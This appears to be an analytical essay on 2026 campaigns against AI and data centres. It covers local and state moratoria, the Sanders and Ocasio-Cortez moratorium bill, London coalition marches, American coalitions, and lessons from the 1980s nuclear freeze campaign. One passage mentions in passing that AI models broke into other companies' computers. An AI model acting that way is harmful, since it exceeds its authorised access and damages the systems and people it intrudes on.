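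Some local governments now pause data centre development before anyone has applied to build. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached its neighbours, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through the end of 2031 to protect its water supply. In Superior, Wisconsin, the council passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion centre across the state line in Minnesota.

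States have been slower. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and New York's Governor Hochul later launched the first statewide moratorium, which covers new hyperscale data centres (the very large kind that cloud companies use). In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) described governors and legislators elsewhere as "iffy" about following New York.

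Two states then froze permits without calling it a ban. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Texas stopped issuing certain environmental permits on 21 September while it audits demands on the grid and reviews water use. Oregon followed on 9 October with a freeze on air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the American capacity they expect in 2028, so they consider a long freeze there the biggest risk to the build-out. The state's grid operator aimed to file its audit by 10 December, but someone still has to decide to reopen permitting. Texas's Republican governor, who is worried about the grid, may therefore delay more computing power than hundreds of local campaigns have.

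### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

If one town refuses a data centre, the developer may find another that accepts it, which gives opponents a reason to seek a state moratorium. Developers can also move between states, which is an argument for a national one. In December 2025 more than 200 groups, led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium because of electricity bills and climate change. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Sanders was the first member of Congress to back them. On 25 March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill to pause the building of new data centres.

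The bill gave the demand a different justification, the dangers of AI. The draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists 16 findings, which explain why Congress is acting. Only one concerns what a data centre uses, describing a Meta site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The rest are warnings about AI or calls to regulate or slow it, many from the people building it. They include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and statements by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined.

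The findings also quote the 2023 open letter's question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", its request for a six-month pause, and the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither the letter nor the 2025 call asked anyone to stop building data centres. The sociologist David Snow and his colleagues called this kind of link "frame bridging", in which a campaign joins two grievances that people had held separately.

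Some evidence suggests that residents were making the connection too. Jacob Montgomery, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Iowa Public Radio his impression was that general unease about AI was part of the opposition, along with resentment at giving up land "to benefit billionaires out in Silicon Valley". Gallup found in March that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, but the poll result does not measure how many of them wanted to slow AI down.

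The Act would halt the construction or upgrading of any data centre used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes, and has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. This wording would probably also cover some large scientific supercomputers. Unlike most local moratoria, the Act would stop work on projects already under construction.

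Congress would have to pass one or more further laws before building could resume. The table lists what those laws must ensure, and its right-hand column gives an interpretation of whose concerns each condition mainly addresses.

| Condition for lifting the halt | Who mainly wants it |
|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release, covering safety, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" | AI safety and civil-rights campaigners |
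| Policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public | Workers |
| New data centres do not raise electricity or other utility bills | Households |
| They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Climate and conservation groups |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Neighbours |
| They receive no government subsidy | Taxpayers |
| They create union jobs with strong labour standards | Building unions |

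A law would also have to end the moratorium expressly. A later Congress could pass such a law after meeting only some of the conditions, or none, so they are less binding than they look. They are better understood as a programme that the sponsors want to bargain for.

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, Noor judged it "highly unlikely" to pass the Senate. It has not become law and, like the superintelligence ban, will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January. But the idea has spread among candidates. NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, held a rally outside an OpenAI and Oracle site and said that officials "cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails".

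### Jobs, taxes and construction abroad

Supporters of data centres first argue that they create jobs. A lawyer for the St. Charles project listed "the jobs", "the tax revenues" and "the construction jobs". Montgomery replies that most of the jobs so far have been short-term, because the finished buildings are highly automated. Estimates of permanent jobs run from dozens to hundreds per site. That is little for a city, but it could transform New Florence, Missouri, a town of 700 people where developers are building a data centre.

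Tax revenue is a better argument for data centres, and Peculiar's mayor was right that a poor town loses some by refusing them. The amount depends on how much tax the state has already waived. Indiana offers data centres tax breaks that can last 50 years. Politicians who want the industry have begun to object to such terms. Nebraska's Republican governor, Jim Pillen, called data centres "a necessity" in August but withdrew a package of incentives, writing that "billion-dollar companies are well-positioned to pay their own way". The Act would also ban subsidies, but its halt would deny towns any revenue for as long as it lasted.

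The third argument is that other countries will build whatever America refuses to. Technology companies say they need the facilities to stay competitive with China. Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that President Trump has said communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated the problem of construction abroad. Their bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, and would restrict resale of equipment already abroad. Probably no country has laws like those in the table, so this would amount to an embargo on allies as well as China. It would hurt foreign builders badly, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But it could not remove chips already running in foreign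 data centres or stop China from making its own, and it would give other governments a strong reason to develop alternatives. The export ban is therefore a better answer to construction abroad than critics who mention only China acknowledge, but it would work only while other countries depend on American hardware.

### Does the demand serve everyone who signs it?

People can agree on a moratorium before they agree on what should happen next. A political scientist at Saint Louis University told Iowa Public Radio that opponents' "ideal preferences don't align", but that for now they can all say they hate the projects and want a pause to study them. Some organisations have already marked where they disagree. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, signed the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a shared list of demands, but added a footnote specifying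 which ones it endorsed, including all the local measures and the calls for state and regional moratoria.

Concessions over a data centre's location, size or power costs give some opponents a reason to stop campaigning but leave the amount of computing much the same. Neighbours may be content if a project moves or shrinks. In November 2024, the developer DC Blox withdrew a plan for two or more storeys near Richmond, Virginia, and three months later it proposed a smaller, single-storey building farther from homes. Households worried about their bills may be content if the company pays for its own power. An Illinois bill that would have required developers to pay for renewable generation and grid upgrades failed this spring, but its sponsors are still negotiating. Some developers already offer credits towards household electricity bills.

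Campaigners against superintelligence gain almost nothing from these settlements. Moving a data centre to the next county and giving it its own solar farm does not make the models trained there any safer. Even the Act would leave existing data centres running, and companies could keep training more capable models in them. Sanders proposed a separate ban on superintelligence six months later, which suggests that he did not think halting construction was enough.

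Critics of AI would gain something from a lasting national halt on building data centres. Barkin and colleagues expect 62 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2028, and builders have not started on most of it. Without that capacity, companies could train and run fewer large models. But the critics would need the halt to continue after residents have won protection from higher bills and building unions want their members back at work. The groups whose demands are easiest to meet have the least reason to keep supporting the halt until the others get what they want.

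Of the 20 main candidates for governor whom Barkin and colleagues examined before the November elections, nine wanted to pause new construction and 11 wanted to set conditions on it. Both parties were split about evenly. The most common conditions concerned water studies, infrastructure costs and disclosure, and a developer can meet all of them without changing its AI.

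## What happens to demands when other movements join?

Pull the Plug, which organised a march about AI in London on 5 December 2026, mainly wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about the technology. Thirty-five people who live near Great Torrington in north Devon came by coach to join the march. They want to stop a company called XLinks from building a huge data centre and a battery store there. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), a report in the newspaper Socialist Worker, describes other marchers. Campaigners from Brick Lane in east London fear that a data centre on the site of an old brewery will speed up gentrification, and students expect to graduate into unemployment.

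Each of these groups could campaign alone for exactly what it wants, but to campaign together they have to agree on a shared demand, even if that is only the wording of a banner.

### Connecting grievances

In a 1986 paper on how movements recruit, David Snow and three colleagues described several ways of connecting grievances. One is frame bridging, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez used in their data centre bill. Another is frame extension, in which a campaign takes up a concern incidental to its main aim because potential recruits care about it. PauseAI does this when it talks about unemployment to people who find extinction hard to imagine.

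Extension can leave a demand unchanged. PauseAI, for example, still asks for a pause. Bridging is more likely to require negotiation, because it often brings in an organisation with its own members and demands. But in a 2000 review of the research, Benford and Snow noted that extension had led to quarrels in the American peace movement over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

Irreplaceable, the American group behind the Freeze AI walkout of 20 October 2026, combines several grievances on one web page. It quotes people inside the AI companies, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. It then accuses the companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities. These harms have little in common except that Irreplaceable blames the same companies for them. The group also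 attributes the extinction warnings to people who build AI, so a partner who doubts the warnings can still use them as evidence that the companies are reckless.

Outside Meta's London office in February, a host asked marchers whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Groups that blame the same companies can easily agree that those companies should have less power, but they may still disagree about what anyone should be allowed to do with AI.

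### Threats that bring movements together

In *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (2003), the sociologist Nella Van Dyke studied 2,644 protest events by left-wing American students between 1930 and 1990 to see when movements join forces. Local threats tended to unite groups within a single movement, while alliances between different movements were associated with larger threats that affected several kinds of people.

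The data centre disputes fit the first finding. Campaigners in Peculiar, Missouri, got yard signs from people fighting a data centre in Indiana. The People's AI Action Plan fits the second. More than 90 American organisations launched it in July 2025, days before President Trump was due to announce his own AI plan and about three weeks after the Senate voted down the proposed override of state AI laws. In its announcement, the AI Now Institute complained about AI in schools, hospitals, policing and immigration, so teachers' unions, nurses and civil-rights lawyers all had reason to feel threatened by the same policy.

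Van Dyke's finding explains the London marches less well. PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in February, months before AI models broke into other companies' computers. The big AI story that week was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the marchers Transformer asked had not been following it. By November the danger looked greater, but the two groups marched separately. A large threat may make an alliance more likely without being enough to keep it together.

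Her study also concerns whether alliances form, so it cannot be used to predict what they will demand. Because the students were all on the left, the study gives little guidance on alliances between left and right.

### London, February to December 2026

Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken and former film story editor Harry Atkinson set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer. The group focuses on the harm AI is already doing. On 28 February it marched with PauseAI past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, in what PauseAI's invitation called the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups".

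Smaller groups brought other causes. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* reports that Mad Youth Organise wanted a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and that Black Sox, which works for equity for Africa and the Global South, supported the march. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, told the crowd that power requests for new data centres came to 50 gigawatts, while the whole country's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that month. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

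Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, said the marchers did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". The coalition's written demand was almost as general. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition wanted AI "to be made safe, and democratically controlled by the public". The partners also kept their own demands. PauseAI asked company heads to support a pause in principle, while Pull the Plug and a group called Assemble asked for citizens' assemblies.

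PauseAI UK's director, Miller, wrote in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that he had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. But he had set up a separate sign-up page and separate demands to keep his group's message on "the risks of future AI". The groups also used different names for the event. The invitation called it the March Against the Machines, a name Pull the Plug used again in December, but *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's 2026 review of its work, calls it the March for AI Safety.

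Estimates of the turnout differ by a factor of ten or more. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands". Pull the Plug told Transformer that 500 people took part over the whole day, including an assembly in a church hall afterwards. PauseAI said more than 300, Transformer gave about 300 at the peak, and Real Media saw "around a couple of hundred". About 300 seems the best estimate. The figure of 500 is hard to explain, because Real Media counted only dozens at the assembly, though people who joined the march late or left early may account for some of the difference.

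In the autumn, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched two weeks apart, both from the BBC to Downing Street. Miller called PauseAI UK's 21 November event the March Against AI Extinction. Mills puts its turnout at around 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says "hundreds". Mills and Socialist Worker both report hundreds at the 5 December march. Mills lists Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion as its organisers, but not PauseAI.

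Pull The Plug's invitation to its December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists these grievances: misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, pressure on public services, environmental damage, and harm to women, racialised people and trans people. People signing up could choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The invitation does not mention extinction, although Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

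### Asking for citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. House of Commons committees commissioned one on climate change, which reported in 2020, but its conclusions were only advice. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* calls on the British government to fund "binding" assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

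The demand for a binding assembly is useful to a coalition because it specifies who should decide and leaves the decision open. An illustrator who wants payment for copied pictures and a farmer who wants to protect the water supply can both support an assembly, each hoping to persuade it. This openness also makes the demand's strength hard to judge. An assembly might recommend labels on AI-generated images or a ban on large models, and the government would have promised to follow either recommendation.

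Demanding a citizens' assembly is riskier for a group that already knows what it wants. PauseAI cannot be sure that an assembly would choose a pause, and if it didn't, PauseAI might have to oppose a process it had demanded. Some people in the AI safety community also distrust the public's judgement on scientific questions, pointing to attitudes to vaccines and nuclear power. Supporters of assemblies answer that members spend days learning about the subject, which few voters or poll respondents do.

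Ministers also could not guarantee that an assembly's decisions would be binding. They could promise to carry them out, but Parliament could refuse to pass any law the decisions required. Transformer notes that climate and economic campaigns have often asked for such assemblies, with little success. The idea has support outside the protest groups, for example in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Pull the Plug said it would organise an assembly itself if the government refused, and it scheduled a meeting after the December march to discuss the results of what it calls "the UK’s first major Citizens’ Assembly on AI".

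### Three American coalitions

The People's AI Action Plan has the longest list of partners and the least specific shared demand. Its partners include the Service Employees International Union, Friends of the Earth, the Writers Guild of America East and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are not among them. The partners agreed that AI policy should put the public's well-being before technology companies' profits. According to the AI Now Institute, the "concrete pathways" would come from the endorsing organisations' separate work.

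The People's AI Action Plan lets a union campaign on jobs and an environmental group on pollution, and each can cite the other's support. But a legislator who wanted to adopt the plan would have to ask the groups behind it which policies they meant. The plan's immediate purpose was to give journalists and politicians an alternative to the White House plan, and agreeing on a common position mattered more for that than drafting a bill.

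The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March 2026 has signatories from a much wider political range. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it, as did Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The declaration contains 34 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and corporate accountability.

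Some of the principles are close to legislative proposals. The signatories want mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. The full list is long enough for a conservative and a union leader to each find principles they care about. They don't have to decide which principle comes first, though they would if Congress offered to enact one in exchange for dropping the rest.

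The declaration's breadth is also partly due to its convenor, the Future of Life Institute, which helped coordinate it. The institute had launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss its work as "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. Because that criticism is about the consequences of restricting AI, a long list of signatories does not rebut it.

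Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), climate activists, leaders of civil-rights organisations and national unions founded it to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal legislation. Its page for the October walkout lists 18 partners, including Food & Water Watch, Schools Drop ICE and Stop the AI Race. They shared one slogan, "Freeze AI Now", which Irreplaceable modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of 1982.

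The walkout's demand was not entirely clear. KQED reports that the protesters demanded a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it, but in a caption in the same article it reports that they demanded "more meaningful regulations". Congress could pass such regulations without any company pausing its work. Signs outside OpenAI's San Francisco office read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

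KQED saw about two dozen people in San Francisco and reports that activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. If every rally were that size, the national total would be about 1,200 people, but it could be much higher or lower because there is no particular reason to think San Francisco was typical.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, belongs to all three American coalitions. One has a plan with no joint list of policies, another has a declaration of 34 principles, and the third demands a freeze within 15 months. Public Citizen could endorse all three, presumably because none required it to give up the others.

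### Do grievances multiply while the demand gets simpler?

The five cases give more support to the idea that each new partner adds a grievance than to the idea that the shared demand becomes simpler so that everyone can accept it.

| Coalition | Partners | Main grievances | Shared demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble and others | Extinction, jobs, art, children's safety, energy and water | "Slow down"; AI made safe and democratically controlled |
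| London, December 2026 | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Surveillance, misinformation, copyright, discrimination, data centres | Regulate AI and halt data centre expansion |
| People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | More than 90 unions, civil-rights, environmental and consumer groups | Jobs, policing, health care, pollution, children online | Put the public before technology companies |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions, churches, AI safety groups, politicians and commentators of left and right | Replacement of workers, concentrated power, unaccountable companies | 34 principles |
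| Freeze AI walkout, October 2026 | Irreplaceable and 18 partners | Extinction, jobs, climate, surveillance, data centres | "Freeze AI Now" |

The declaration is the clearest exception. Its wide membership produced a long list of demands, as often happens when coalitions write a document, because the organisers can easily add a clause for each partner. The marches and the walkout had simple demands, but that may have more to do with the form of protest than with the number of groups taking part, since a banner has room for only a few words.

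A group with few partners can still make complicated demands. Stop AI wrote its long list of bans and restrictions alone, but when it marched with several other groups in San Francisco in November 2026, the only demand was a treaty.

Most of these cases also lack a demand from before partners joined to compare with the later one. Irreplaceable was calling for a freeze within about two months of its launch, so there is no sign that a more complicated demand became simpler as partners joined. PauseAI UK comes closest to a proper comparison, because it marched with partners in February and under its own name in November. In February, it shared a call to "slow down" with its partners. In November, according to Mills, it wanted a formal moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. That fits the hypothesis, although PauseAI also kept a more specific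 demand of its own in February.

Simplifying a demand can make it weaker or stronger. "Slow down" is a weaker demand than PauseAI's pause, since a company could comply by delaying a model for a month. "Freeze AI", taken literally, goes further than what most of Irreplaceable's partners were campaigning for separately. Both are simple because they leave out the details that a law would need, such as which systems it covers and what ends the restriction.

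Groups with different worries can march together for a halt partly because "slow down" doesn't say which problem comes first, so each group can assume it is their own. The problems need different remedies. A pause in training bigger models would not remove a deepfake app that people already use or pay an illustrator for copied work, and taking the app off the market would not stop the next training run.

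### The argument over wide alliances

Campaigners who favour wide alliances mostly argue that they need more supporters. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab recommends learning from the climate movement. Some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others help elect candidates or buy shares to influence energy companies. Rogers thinks this variety works because the groups share an overall goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She is unsure whether AI groups could agree on one, but suggests they might if they met regularly.

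Lurken sees no need to choose between present and future harms, and told Transformer that "there's good points on both sides". A few issues involve both. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke in February about autonomous weapons, which worry both people who fear losing control of AI and people who oppose its current military uses. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that no issue was more likely than autonomous weapons to make the public view AI as a threat.

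The London figures only weakly support the argument from numbers. About a year earlier, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group calls the February march "a great success of coalition building" and says that both groups were represented in equal numbers. If this means that each group supplied half the marchers, joining forces roughly doubled the turnout. But PauseAI UK drew at least as many people in November, and perhaps three times as many, apparently without Pull the Plug's help.

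The chapter had also estimated that attendance at its protests was doubling every seven months. Growth at that rate from 300 in February would give about 700 by late November, which is between the two reported figures. The summer's security failures probably helped turnout. PauseAI UK expects progress in AI to be the main reason people join, and thinks that focusing on future dangers lets it grow faster than groups that focus on existing harm. The December figure for Pull the Plug, "hundreds", is too vague to test that.

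Opponents of a wide alliance fear losing control of the message. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, predicted that a mass movement would be "captured by reductive overtones" and promote misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that AI safety would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a bad understanding of the situation. He cited the water use of data centres as an example of where the two sides disagree.

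The Devon dispute shows why that disagreement is hard to avoid. XLinks says its cooling will run in a closed loop and not drain local water supplies. The councillor on the march told Socialist Worker that the site would need billions of litres in an extremely dry year. If that figure proved badly wrong, opponents could use it to discredit the whole march, including people who came because of surveillance or extinction. But people who live beside a proposed site may know things about it that an AI researcher doesn't. Rogers thinks technical experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects, and finds some experts "very rude and dismissive".

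The evidence is mixed on the worry that extinction will disappear among other causes. Pull the Plug's December invitation did not mention it, and in February Transformer reported that the environment was among the subjects marchers raised most. However, most groups in Irreplaceable's coalition formed for reasons other than extinction risk, and the coalition's appeal prominently features the companies' own warnings about human extinction. By September 2026 several people at the leading companies were saying publicly that AI might kill everyone, which made the subject easier for other movements to adopt.

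Miller has noticed that most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad protest until they have to work with groups that do not emphasise extinction. One blogger who thinks AI companies are worryingly close to superintelligence went to their first protest in February and came away with "mixed feelings" (philh (2026), in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*). Others in AI safety complained that the protest had felt like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, and were reminded that some people who fear extinction are on the left.

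That complaint leads to the fear that AI will become a partisan issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that AI campaigners had to avoid this "at all costs". His group accepts people whatever their reason for concern about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. PauseAI UK says it stays strictly non-partisan by keeping to a single issue and using politically neutral language. Staying non-partisan would be hard on a march like the one in December, where an organiser described AI as "extractive capitalism at its worst". Socialist Worker chose that remark for its report, though, and a conservative newspaper might have chosen a different one.

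The American coalitions show that a campaign can combine many issues without attracting a wide range of political groups. The walkout included more grievances than most AI campaigns do, but its partners were mostly progressive groups. The declaration attracted prominent conservatives, who only had to sign a text rather than march with other supporters. Even if Democrats controlled Congress, a bill to freeze AI would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Bannon's support would probably help more with either than the support of another progressive group.

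## What happened to the single demand of the nuclear freeze campaign?

Irreplaceable called for a freeze on AI, taking as its model the American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. That campaign had support from both parties, which most AI coalitions lack. A Democratic and a Republican senator sponsored its proposal in March 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a version the following spring. But the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

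Admirers and critics of the AI campaigns both now cite the nuclear freeze. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends it to people who want to stop companies from replacing workers with machines. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, calls the campaigners who have adopted it dogmatic. The article's summary repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

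### Why Forsberg asked two governments to stop

Randall Forsberg had worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm before she began a doctorate on defence policy at MIT. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in mid-1979 she wanted American peace groups to unite behind both a nuclear freeze and a "nonintervention regime", which would keep powerful countries from using force in weaker ones. By December, when she spoke to the anti-nuclear organisation Mobilization for Survival, she had dropped the call for nonintervention.

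The main groups behind that organisation already wanted a moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but only for the United States. Forsberg told them to ask the same of the Soviet Union. She recalled saying that if they did, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

In April 1980 her institute and three religious peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft built to carry them. The new demand would have stopped far more weapons than the old one, but it required less unilateral action from the United States, which would have to stop only if the Soviet Union did too.

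The condition that a freeze bind both superpowers suited public opinion. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* cites surveys in which more than 80% of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons. But 82% opposed disarming unilaterally, and 85% thought in 1984 that the Soviet Union was hostile and untrustworthy. *How to Save the World*, by the sociologist David Meyer, explains that governments had usually defeated anti-nuclear movements by replacing the fear of nuclear war with fear of an armed enemy. A freeze that also bound the enemy was an answer to that tactic.

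Forsberg also thought that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were too technical. She thought SALT II, the arms treaty then before the Senate, was too weak to excite anyone. She wanted to combine warnings about nuclear war with one concrete first step, so that frightened people would have something to work for.

But a review of the polls quoted by Kemper found that people supported a freeze only if it applied to both sides, they trusted that it could be verified, and they believed the two arsenals were about equal. Opponents could therefore argue that any one of these conditions was not met, without having to defend the arms race.

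### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over peace organisations first, then large interest groups, then the wider public, before entering elections. To the dismay of the movement's leaders, supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze on the local ballot in November 1980 without waiting for this, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Lovely notes that Reagan carried the same districts.

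The campaign then worked hard to look like middle America. Its organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Wittner puts it at nearly a million, while the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* gives about 750,000. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. Together, the state referendums and local ballots covered about a third of the electorate.

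The demand was already changing by then. The theme of the New York march was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which added social spending to the call for a halt. In California, the demand narrowed. Harold Willens, a millionaire with connections in the Democratic Party, brought the state campaign money and publicity, but he wanted to remove its links to other issues, including moving money from weapons to civilian purposes, one of Forsberg's own long-term goals. Kemper considers the resulting text inoffensive and tame. Still, organisers collected more than 700,000 valid signatures for it, twice as many as they needed.

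Congress weakened the demand much more than Willens had. Forsberg wanted an immediate freeze. In March 1982, Senator Edward Kennedy and the Oregon Republican Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that left the president to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual verifiable freeze". This gave the decision to Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze.

The House debated a freeze resolution for more than 40 hours in the spring of 1983. Members amended it to make it advisory, and 278 of them then voted for it. In May the House also released $625 million for testing and deploying the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Members could support both because the resolution was not binding. The Republican-led Senate rejected its own version.

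In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and the campaign worked for their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale. The party also supported two new nuclear missiles and the deployment of others in Western Europe. Reagan won easily. By the end of the year, according to Kemper, the freeze campaign had used up its money and exhausted its volunteers.

### How the White House tried to split the coalition

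Reagan first gave the campaign two inconsistent answers. On 16 March 1982 he said that a freeze did not go far enough, because he wanted to reduce the arsenals. Two weeks later he said that a freeze would make a Soviet lead permanent. This second argument challenged the public's belief that the arsenals were equal, but it was only partly true. Peterson (2011) explains in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* that the Soviet Union was ahead in land-based long-range missiles, while the United States was ahead at sea and in the air.

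The administration also looked for issues that would divide the freeze's supporters. Catholic bishops backed a freeze but opposed abortion, which put them at odds with many of the secular activists who ran the campaign. Peterson found a White House memo from December 1982 that called abortion a "public relations goldmine" for this reason. Another official assumed that "virtually all" evangelical Christians would side with Reagan, but a 1983 poll found that they supported a freeze by three to one, like other Americans.

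Reagan meanwhile claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

Peterson's memos are good evidence of what the White House intended but weak evidence that the White House succeeded. The freeze won nearly all its referendums after months of attacks. Wittner reports that support for the freeze averaged 72% in five polls taken in 1983, almost exactly the same as the year before.

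Reagan's most effective reply was probably the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield that he announced in March 1983. It offered people who feared nuclear war a different remedy, so they did not have to change their minds about the danger. Forsberg's demand covered only nuclear weapons and the vehicles that carried them, so the campaign's slogan was of little use against a defensive system.

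### Quarrels among the campaigners

Robert Benford studied disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, for *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993). He sorted their disputes into three types. Diagnostic disputes were about what was wrong, for instance whether to talk about the underlying causes of the arms race or only about the weapons. Prognostic disputes were about the remedy. Disputes over resonance were about which presentation would persuade the public, and could arise even among people who agreed on the problem and the remedy. Benford thought such disputes could help a movement as well as harm it.

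These types of disagreement are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. If Willens shared Forsberg's wish to move money out of weapons and only thought it would lose votes, their argument in California was about resonance; if he did not share it, the argument was about the remedy. The ballot text would have been the same either way, so an outsider reading it could not tell whether the campaign had changed its goals or only how it presented them.

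The single demand let campaigners put off their disagreements. European campaigners, for example, complained that the Americans gave too little attention to the missiles about to arrive in Europe. American groups also disagreed about what causes war. Some blamed the policies of the great powers, some the lack of effective international institutions, and some a culture that accepts violence. All of them could march for a freeze, but those who blamed the great powers saw it as a large part of the answer, while the others saw it as only a beginning.

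These differences were visible again after the freeze campaign faded. In *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith (1996) surveyed peace organisations in 1988 and 1992 and found that the organisations had shifted their focus from agreements between two powers towards international cooperation more generally.

### Meyer's account of the decline

Meyer (1993) argues in *Institutionalizing Dissent* that American institutions dissolved the movement partly by giving it access. He starts from James Madison's design for the US government, which divides power among many bodies. Protesters can usually find an official who will listen, but not one who can grant the whole demand. Meyer identifies three processes that break up a movement: marginalisation, which pushes its more radical members to the edge; depoliticisation, which takes the conflict out of the issue;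 and institutionalisation, which turns protest into lobbying, elections and other routine politics.

Politicians adopted the word "freeze", removed much of its content, and gave activists a resolution to lobby for and a candidate to elect. In a passage that Kemper quotes, Meyer says the alliance put the freeze on the front page, but "without the meaning the early supporters intended". Meyer's doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984*, describes how conventional politics overshadowed protest as the movement won acceptance, and how the coalition began to fray.

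According to Meyer, protest declines once a government looks capable of managing a problem, even if it hasn't solved it, because people then see less reason to march. His example is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Protest had helped bring it about, but the number of tests rose afterwards because both sides moved them underground.

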